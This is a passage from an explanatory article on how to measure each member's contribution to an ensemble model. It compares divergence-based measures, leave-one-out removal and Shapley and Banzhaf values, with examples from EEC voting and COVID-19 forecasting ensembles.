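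Mostly, though, the average divergences give the same information as the ability scores. The correlation between the two across the twelve members is −0.94. This is expected when an ensemble is usually right, because a member that resembles it will usually be right too. The divergence does have a practical advantage, which is that a designer could calculate it on new, unlabelled images.

Neither column shows how good the designs are in general. The members learned only from the ensemble's loss, so the single-layer network might have done better if Atto had trained it separately.

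### What the histograms add

Two members can have the same average divergence even if one often disagrees moderately with the ensemble and the other disagrees strongly but rarely. The separable network with 48, 80 and 48 filters and one of the intermediate combiners both average 0.07. Atto's histograms show that the network has many moderately large divergences, while the combiner's are very small except on rare images, and none exceeds 0.5.

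A histogram shows how often a member diverges but not on which images. If two members each diverge on 10% of the images, their histograms could be identical whether those are the same images or different ones. Distinguishing these cases requires the full table of divergences by member and image, which Atto's method produces before any averaging.

A histogram also doesn't show which members were right. Atto gives two examples in which the ensemble answered "I" for an image of an O and most of its members were wrong. In the first, the correct members were the three with many moderately large divergences. In the second, they were the member closest to the ensemble on average and one of the intermediate combiners.

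A divergence also mixes disagreement about the answer with differences in confidence. If the ensemble gives "I" a probability of 0.99 and a member gives it 0.6, they choose the same letter and the divergence is 0.158. If the ensemble gives it 0.55 and the member gives it 0.45, they choose different letters, but the divergence is only 0.008.

Atto reports no learned weights, class activation maps or tests with members removed for DRAGONFLY, so the experiment does not test the criticism of weights and maps. A comparison would have been informative because the single-layer network's divergence of 0.30 is compatible with a large, small or zero final weight.

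### A member can resemble the ensemble without influencing it

Ensembles A, B and C, which have equal weights and identical outputs, provide a simple test. The table gives each member's average softlog divergence from its ensemble.

| | A (members agree) | B (members take turns) | C (member 1 is always better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.031 |

The measure separates A from B, which uniform weights cannot do, according to Atto. But the averages for B and C are similar, and in C they rank the members in the wrong order, because member 2 is closer to the ensemble although the ensemble would do better without it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem, with values of 0.047 for member 1 and 0.030 for member 2.

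The members' separate divergences do distinguish B from C, because each one alternates between 0.039 and 0.031 in B and never changes in C. But that difference of 0.008 would be easy to miss in real data, and it doesn't show which member is right.

One-hot weights are Atto's other case. Consider again an ensemble that gives all its weight to member 1, with three candidates for member 2.

| Member 2 | Weight | Average divergence | Usefulness if member 1 failed |
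|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of member 1 | 0 | 0.0001 | could replace it almost completely |
| Failure that learned nothing | 0 | 0.092 | none |
| Specialist | 0 | 0.142 | could replace it on 35% of inputs |

The divergences differ among members that all have zero weight, so here too the measure shows differences that the weights don't. It identifies the near-copy as a possible replacement. But it puts the useless member closer to the ensemble than the specialist is, because the specialist differs from member 1 on every input, while the useless member matches member 1 on the inputs where member 1 is undecided.

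The near-copy also shows why a small divergence is not evidence of influence. It has no effect on the ensemble's output, yet its own output is almost identical to the ensemble's. An exact copy with zero weight would have a divergence of zero.

A large weight can also bring a member's output close to the ensemble's. If an ensemble averages the probabilities of two members with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first member's probabilities are always nine times closer to the ensemble's than the second's are, even on inputs where only the second is right. DRAGONFLY's intermediate combiners make divergence even harder to interpret. The combiner that Atto lists with the best member has nearly the same ability as that member, 89.4%, and the same divergence, 0.06. If the combiner mostly passes on that member's output, both small divergences reflect the same information.

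Conversely, a member whose output diverges widely from the ensemble's can still influence it. For example, if a member always confused I with O and was certain each time, an ensemble that allowed negative weights could reverse its answers and classify every image correctly. The member's divergence from the ensemble would then be close to one.

### Divergence can be a benefit

Atto describes the members closest to DRAGONFLY's output as its "leaders". Research on diversity gives a reason to value distance instead. Jeffares and colleagues show that under score averaging with log loss, an ensemble's diversity is exactly

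$$\sum_j w_j\, D_{\text{KL}}(\bar{\mathbf{q}}\,\|\,\mathbf{p}_j)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{q}}$ is the ensemble's output and $\mathbf{p}_j$ is member $j$'s. Suppose two members with equal weights give the correct one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. Score averaging gives it 0.75. The members' average loss is 0.399 and the ensemble's is 0.288. The difference is 0.112, apart from rounding, and it equals the average of the two KL divergences, 0.092 and 0.131.

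Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend such results to a broad range of losses, provided that the combination rule matches the loss. For a given average loss among the members, the ensemble does better the further its members' outputs are from its own. Wood and colleagues warn against simply maximising diversity, because pushing members apart can also make them less accurate. One therefore cannot tell whether a member's divergence from the ensemble is good or bad without knowing that member's own loss.

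Researchers often use divergence to describe a whole ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) averages the members' KL divergences from the ensemble's mean prediction and uses the average as a measure of diversity, without estimating how much each member contributes.

Dividing that total among the members is less reliable. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which studies ensembles of AI forecasters, ranks each model by how much worse the next-best team without it performs. It takes a large drop as a sign that the model supplied a disproportionate share of the diversity. But two members with equal weights are always equally far from their average, so each supplies half of the diversity even when, as in ensemble C, removing one makes the ensemble worse and removing the other makes it better.

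Another approach is to compare each member with the other members instead of with the combined output, so that its own weight cannot shift the reference point towards it. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) defines a model's "dissent contribution" as one minus its average similarity to the rest of the panel. It estimates how much of the variation in dissent depends on the model and how much on the case, and finds that the model's identity has a detectable effect. The study uses questions with no single correct answer, so accuracy cannot serve as a guide. An exact copy of another panel member would have a lower dissent score than a model with a distinctive view, but neither score would show whether the panel's answer depended on that model.

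## What do removing members and sharing out credit reveal?

A member's output can resemble the ensemble's without influencing it. Measuring influence requires working out how the ensemble's output would change if the member were absent or had answered differently. Voting theorists have worked on this problem since the 1940s, because the number of votes a person holds is a poor guide to how often those votes change the outcome.

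Suppose three members have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs more than half of the total. Any two of them can win together, and none can win alone. All three are therefore equally powerful, although one has only 2% of the weight.

A voter can also have weight but no power. From 1958 to 1972, Germany, France and Italy had four votes each in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. As *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) explains, a proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Each of the others had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

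In policy areas that did not require a Commission proposal, a decision also needed the support of four of the six countries. Luxembourg was then decisive in one situation, when Germany, France and Italy were in favour and Belgium and the Netherlands were against. Those three had 12 votes but needed a fourth country. Luxembourg had the same weight under both rules but had voting power only under the second.

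*A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) measures a voter's power as the probability that the voter is decisive when all the others vote at random. Under the rule for Commission proposals, this probability was 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and zero for Luxembourg. Yet Luxembourg would have been on the winning side half the time by luck. How often a member agrees with the ensemble's decision is therefore a poor measure of its influence.

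These probabilities also assume that the voters act independently. If Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had first taken a majority vote among themselves and then voted as a bloc, all three would have had the same power, 3/16. Members of real ensembles are rarely independent either, so working out how often a member is decisive in practice requires the members' outputs on real data, not just the weights and the voting rule.

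### Removal, Shapley values and Banzhaf values

Let $N$ be the full set of $n$ members, and let $v(S)$ be the payoff of a sub-ensemble $S$, such as its accuracy. The simplest measure is leave-one-out removal, which compares the full ensemble with the ensemble that lacks member $i$:

$$r_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

When the payoff is accuracy over a dataset, a member's added value is the drop in accuracy when it is removed. This measures the member's effect only when all the others are present. The Shapley and Banzhaf values, which come from game theory, also include its effect in smaller groups.

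For the Shapley value, imagine that the members join one at a time in a random order. Each member's value is the average change in payoff when it joins:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Banzhaf value averages the same changes but counts every subset of the other members equally:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

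In this example, three equally weighted classifiers, P, Q and R, vote on an image with two possible classes. P and Q are right and R is wrong. A group's payoff is 1 if its majority is right, 1/2 if it ties and 0 if its majority is wrong or it has no members. The table shows how the payoff changes when P or R joins each possible group.

| Members already present | Change when P joins | Members already present | Change when R joins |
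|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | none | 0 |
| Q | 0 | P | −1/2 |
| R | +1/2 | Q | −1/2 |
| Q and R | +1/2 | P and Q | 0 |

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of each column, which is 0.5 for P and −0.25 for R. The Shapley value weights the first and last rows by 1/3 and the middle two by 1/6, so P gets 7/12 and R gets −1/6. Q has the same values as P. Removal gives P and Q 0.5 each but gives R zero, because P and Q outvote R and the result is the same without it.

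The three Shapley values add up to 1, the payoff of the full ensemble, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.75. Shapley values are therefore the natural choice for dividing a fixed total, such as a payment to the members' owners.

A Shapley value mixes two of the four meanings of "contribution". The first row reflects how well a member does by itself, and the last row reflects its added value. With only two members, the Shapley value is exactly the average of these two quantities.

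This makes Shapley values useful when one member has all the weight. One example is the earlier ensemble that relies entirely on member 1, with three candidates for member 2. Here the payoff is the average probability that a sub-ensemble gives to the correct class, or 0.5 if it has no members, and the designer is assumed to refit the weights for each sub-ensemble.

| Member 2 | Weight | Effect of removal | Shapley value |
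|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of member 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Failure that learned nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |

The Shapley values rank the three candidates by how well they could replace member 1. But all this credit comes from the case in which member 2 is used alone. If the designer kept the original weights instead of refitting them, member 2 would have no influence in any group that included member 1, and it would still need a weight to receive any credit on its own.

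### Exact values for equal votes

Calculating these values directly requires evaluating every sub-ensemble, and the number of sub-ensembles doubles with each new member. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) gives a faster method for members with equal votes, using the same payoff as in the example with P, Q and R.

With two classes, a member that joins a non-empty group can change the payoff only by creating or breaking a tie, and either one changes it by 1/2. It is therefore enough to count the groups in which this happens. If $n_+$ of the $n$ members are right about an image, the Banzhaf values are

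$$\beta_{\text{right}} = \frac{1}{2^n}\left[\binom{n}{n_+} + 1\right], \qquad \beta_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{1}{2^n}\left[\binom{n}{n_+} - 1\right]$$

The extra 1 comes from the empty group, where adding a right member raises the payoff by 1 instead of 1/2 and adding a wrong member changes nothing. In the example, $\binom{3}{2} = 3$, so the formulas give 4/8 and −2/8, as before. The Shapley value formula is longer because it gives groups of different sizes different weights, but it also depends only on how many members are right.

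On any one image, all the members that are right get the same credit. Over a dataset, a member's value amounts to a weighted accuracy, in which the Banzhaf formula gives the most weight to images where the vote is close. The table shows the credit that a correct member gets in an ensemble of 11.

| Members that are right | Effect of removal | Banzhaf value | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.091 |
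| 10 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.226 | 0.332 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.136 |

A right answer in a 6–5 vote gets about 39 times as much Banzhaf credit as one in a 10–1 vote, but only about three times as much Shapley credit. When one member is right and the other ten are wrong, that member does not change the full ensemble's decision. Its Banzhaf value is almost zero because it is outnumbered in most groups, but its Shapley value is larger because the smallest groups count for more.

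With more than two classes, the payoff of a tie is one divided by the number of tied classes, provided that the correct class is among them. Sarpe and colleagues count the relevant groups with a polynomial. For each wrong class $j$, let $A_j$ be the number of ways to choose fewer than $h$ of its voters, and $B_j$ the number of ways to choose exactly $h$. In the product

$$\prod_j (A_j + B_j\,t)$$

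the coefficient of $t^k$ is the number of groups in which exactly $k$ wrong classes have $h$ votes and no wrong class has more. Suppose two members vote for one wrong class and one member votes for another. For $h = 1$ the product is

$$(1 + 2t)(1 + t) = 1 + 3t + 2t^2$$

Three groups therefore have a single vote for one wrong class, and two have a single vote for each wrong class. Combining these counts with the number of votes for the correct class gives the exact values.

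For two classes, the exact method's running time is proportional to the number of members times the number of test cases. For $n$ members and $\ell$ classes, the time for each distinct pattern of votes grows with $n\ell^2$ for Banzhaf values and $n^3\ell$ for Shapley values. In experiments with two classes, the exact method took less than a second even on the largest datasets, where methods that sample groups or orders of members took up to hundreds or thousands of seconds. Shapley values for many classes took much longer to compute in an ensemble of 150 members.

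### Do the values help to choose members?

Sarpe and colleagues used the values to prune ensembles. They ranked the members on one part of the data, kept the best $k$ and tested the smaller ensemble on another part. On one dataset, an ensemble pruned from 30 models of various kinds was at least as good as the alternatives at every size. On another, with 150 models trained with AdaBoost, the new rankings did only as well as ranking members by stand-alone accuracy.

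They also tested 22 prompts for CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Each prompt is a template that turns a class name into a phrase, and it votes for the class whose phrase best matches the image. On three image datasets, choosing prompts by Shapley or Banzhaf value worked at least as well as choosing them by accuracy. The best selections used between 1 and 17 of the 22 prompts, so some prompts in the full set made the results worse.

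Ranking members by either value is not a direct search for the best small ensemble. A member's credit can come from groups that no designer would deploy, and two good members may make the same mistakes. Sarpe and colleagues describe their values as a useful addition to other pruning methods, and note that a pruned ensemble can have high accuracy but a low F1 score, or the reverse.

The method's main restriction is that every member must cast one vote of equal weight, so it does not cover learned weights, probability averaging or score averaging. For the CLIP experiment, the researchers had to turn each prompt's scores into a single vote, although the original work on CLIP used the scores themselves. They say extending the method to weighted votes is not straightforward.

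### An earlier method that uses probabilities

*The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games* (Rozemberczki and Sarkar, 2021) proposes a method for ensembles that average probabilities in two-class tasks. Each member contributes the probability it gives to the correct class, divided by the number of members in the full ensemble. A group of members succeeds if its contributions total at least a threshold, such as 0.5.

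Dividing by the size of the full ensemble can give credit to a member that makes the correct decision less secure. Suppose three members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Their contributions are 0.30, 0.17 and 0.07, which add up to 0.53, so the full ensemble succeeds. No two contributions add up to 0.5 or more, so each member is essential and gets a third of the credit, a Shapley value of 1/3. But if the designer removed the third member and averaged the other two, the probability of the correct class would rise from 0.53 to 0.70.

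Contributions in this game are never negative, so a member cannot lose credit for a wrong answer. To measure harm, Rozemberczki and Sarkar defined a second game for the cases the ensemble gets wrong, in which members get credit for the probability they give to the wrong class. In an ensemble of 1,000 small neural networks, the larger networks had higher values in both games. They had more influence over both right and wrong decisions, so a high value in the first game does not show that a member helps on balance.

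Averaging over every possible order of $m$ members takes a number of steps that grows with $m!$. The Troupe algorithm instead estimates, for each group size, the chance that a group falls just short of the threshold without a given member but reaches it with that member. It approximates the group's total with a normal distribution, and its time per case grows only with $m^2$.

Tests with nine classifiers on three datasets produced 27 estimates. Of these, 26 were within 5% of the exact value, and the other was about 8% off. In another test, the researchers added random noise to the outputs of half the trees in a forest of 20. Even a little noise clearly lowered those trees' Shapley values, so the method may help find faulty or malicious members.

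### Ten models that forecast COVID-19 deaths

Kim and colleagues measured each member's contribution to a COVID-19 forecasting ensemble with equal weights. Because the weights did not vary, any difference in measured importance had to come from the members' forecasts.

The study covered 109 weeks from November 2020 to November 2022. It used ten models that had each submitted more than 90% of the possible forecasts for 50 states, one to four weeks ahead. Each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles, and the ensemble averaged the models' values at each quantile. The researchers scored forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), an error measure for quantile forecasts in which lower is better.

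They calculated the effect of removing each model from the full ensemble. They also calculated a version of the Shapley value that leaves out the empty group, because it has no forecast to score. A positive number in either of the last two columns means that the model improved the ensemble.

| Model | Average WIS | Effect of removal | Shapley-type value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPagano-RtDriven | 40.2 | 0.71 | 2.81 |
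| Karlen-pypm | 41.2 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 42.8 | 0.17 | 1.87 |
| MOBS-GLEAM_COVID | 45.8 | −0.21 | 1.06 |
| CU-select | 47.3 | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 49.8 | −0.09 | 0.94 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 51.7 | 0.21 | 1.23 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 52.1 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 52.6 | −0.70 | −0.13 |
| PSI-DRAFT | 71.7 | −1.00 | −1.94 |

The rank correlation between accuracy and importance was 0.83 for removal and 0.93 for the Shapley-type value. The rankings differed in the middle of the table and at the top, where Karlen-pypm was slightly less accurate than BPagano-RtDriven but more important by both measures.

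Removing any one of five of the ten models would have improved the ensemble, but only two models have negative Shapley-type values. It is harder for a model to add value when nine others are already present than when there are only one or two. The removal results do not mean that a designer should remove all five at once, because each result assumes that the other nine models remain.

In the Massachusetts example, the least accurate forecast was the most important because it was the only one that was too high, so it offset the others' errors. It came from CovidAnalytics-DELPHI, which had a WIS of 123.4, compared with 20.4 for Karlen-pypm.

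In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, three forecasters predict a quantity whose average is zero. The first always predicts −1, the second −0.5 and the third a positive number $b$. The table gives the increase in expected squared error when each forecaster is removed from the equal-weight average.

| Third forecast | Remove the first | Remove the second | Remove the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 1.5$ | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
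| $b = 3$ | 1.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

When $b$ is 1.5, the third forecaster is the least accurate but the most important, because it exactly cancels the other two forecasters' errors. Once $b$ exceeds 2, the first forecaster becomes the most important, even though its own forecast has not changed, because it does the most to offset the third. A member's importance therefore depends on its role in a particular ensemble and may differ in another.

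### Duplicates and specialists

If an ensemble has two identical members, removing either one leaves its accuracy unchanged, so both get zero credit when credit is measured by removal. Shapley values instead split the credit between them. If each copy is right 90% of the time and guessing without them is right 50% of the time, each copy has a Shapley value of 20 percentage points.

A designer can decide which members to keep by removing the copies separately and then together. Only removing both lowers accuracy, so one copy is redundant. The zeros alone might suggest deleting both members, which would reduce accuracy to chance, and the equal shares alone might suggest keeping both.

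The values also depend on the number of copies. With ten copies, each has a Shapley value of 4 points, still totaling 40. Each copy's Banzhaf value falls to 0.08 points because a copy adds something only when none of the other nine is present. A small value may therefore mean that a member is useless or that it has many substitutes.

When a larger ensemble contains duplicates, the effect of removing one depends on how the designer adjusts the remaining weights. Suppose two copies have weights of 0.6 and zero, and a different member has 0.4. If the designer deletes the first copy and only rescales the remaining weights, the different member receives all the weight. If the designer refits the weights instead, the second copy can receive the 0.6, and the ensemble's output stays the same. Rescaling measures how much the ensemble currently depends on the deleted member, while refitting measures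 whether the ensemble could adapt to its removal.

Averages can also hide a member that matters mainly for one group of cases. Suppose one member corrects the ensemble's decision on 5% of cases and spoils it on 3%, while another corrects 2% and spoils none. Both have an added value of 2 points. If the first member's corrections are all on scans from one hospital, the ensemble's accuracy on that hospital's scans depends on that member far more than the average suggests.

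A member's Shapley or Banzhaf value over a dataset is the average of its values for single cases, so a designer can also average those values within each hospital or class. This works only if the designer thinks of the right groups and has enough data for each. It also cannot credit a specialist for correct answers that have no effect under the combination rule. If only one member in a vote of 11 is right on certain cases, it changes no decisions there, however reliable it is.

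### The payoff and the missing data can change the ranking

Researchers also have to choose a value for an ensemble with no members. Sarpe and colleagues set it to zero, and Kim and colleagues left the empty group out. *Shapley Values as a Strategy for Ensemble Weights Estimation* (Drungilas, Vaičiukynas and colleagues, 2023) used the expected score of random guessing.

The choice can matter a great deal. The ensemble in the first example averages the probabilities of members X, Y and Z. Alone, X and Y are each right on 80% of the images and Z is right on 20%, but Z combined with either X or Y is right on all of them. The table gives each member's value in percentage points of accuracy.

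| Method | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value, empty group scores 0% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Shapley value, empty group scores 50% | 23.3 | 23.3 | 3.3 |
| Shapley-type value without the empty group | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Z can be the most important member, the least important or equal to the others, even though the members' outputs are the same in every row. Scoring the empty group at 50% penalises Z for being worse than a coin toss by itself. Leaving the empty group out removes this penalty.

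The credit each member receives also depends on how accuracy is measured. Drungilas and colleagues used the reciprocal of the log loss as the payoff, so reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.25 raises the payoff by 2, while reducing it from 0.25 to 0.125 raises it by 4, even though the second reduction is half as large. A member therefore gets more credit for the same reduction in loss when it joins a group that is already accurate.

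They then used the Shapley values as combination weights. On two banking datasets, a version that discarded members with negative values did about as well as the other weighting methods or better. But these weights do not measure how much each member contributes to the final ensemble, because the values come from ensembles with equal weights, and using them as weights changes each member's contribution.

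Missing outputs cause another problem. *modelimportance* (Kim, Shandross and colleagues, 2026) presents software that calculates removal and all-subsets values for forecasting ensembles. If a model did not submit a forecast, the user can drop that case, or give the model either the lowest or the average importance of the other models.

The paper demonstrates the software on three flu models and four forecasting tasks, after deliberately deleting two forecasts. One model, PSI-DICE, has removal values of 19.5, 54.7 and 37.3 on three tasks and lacks a forecast for the fourth. Its average is 37.2 if the user drops the missing task, 27.9 if the user fills the gap with the average importance, and −17.6 if the user fills it with the lowest. The baseline model, which has no missing forecasts, averages 28.4, so PSI-DICE ranks above it only when the missing task is dropped.

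In the larger COVID-19 study, the three options gave similar overall patterns. The published table uses the harshest one, and Karlen-pypm came first even with a penalty for the 6.4% of forecasts it missed.

The software also lets the user choose between Shapley-type weights and equal weights for all non-empty groups, as in a Banzhaf value. With ten models, the group of all nine others gets 11% of the total weight under the first option and 0.2% under the second. Both averages consist mostly of ensembles that nobody uses, so removing a model is a better way to measure what it adds to the ensemble in use.

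If members are trained jointly and their errors offset one another, training a new ensemble without one of them would give a fairer comparison than removing it from the trained ensemble, but would take much more computation.

### How hard are the values to calculate?

Removing members one at a time requires only one extra evaluation per member. An all-subsets calculation requires evaluating 1,023 sub-ensembles for ten members and more than a billion for 30. Kim and colleagues consider the all-subsets calculation practical for fewer than about ten models. Storing the members' outputs avoids running them again for each subset, but the calculation still has to score every combination.

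Shapley values are easy to calculate when all votes have equal weight, because members that vote the same way are then interchangeable. This no longer holds when the weights differ. *Quantum Algorithms for Shapley Value Calculation* (Burge, Barbeau and Garcia-Alfaro, 2023) cites proofs that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to calculate in weighted voting, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. For 100 voters with different weights, the direct method would need about $2^{100}$ evaluations. Researchers usually estimate the values from a random sample of groups or orders instead.

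Bassan and colleagues studied Shapley values that divide credit for a prediction among input features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, rather than among ensemble members. Under the usual assumption that the features are independent, a computer can calculate these values efficiently for a single decision tree. For ensembles of trees the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult logical puzzle. The calculation is easier when the ensemble has few trees, but making each tree small does not help in general.

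Dividing credit among an ensemble's members can therefore be much easier than dividing it among the features. In a forest whose trees have equal votes, the method of Sarpe and colleagues needs only each tree's vote on each case, so it can quickly divide the credit among hundreds of trees. Dividing the credit among the features requires working out how the forest would respond to a vast number of inputs that it may never have seen.
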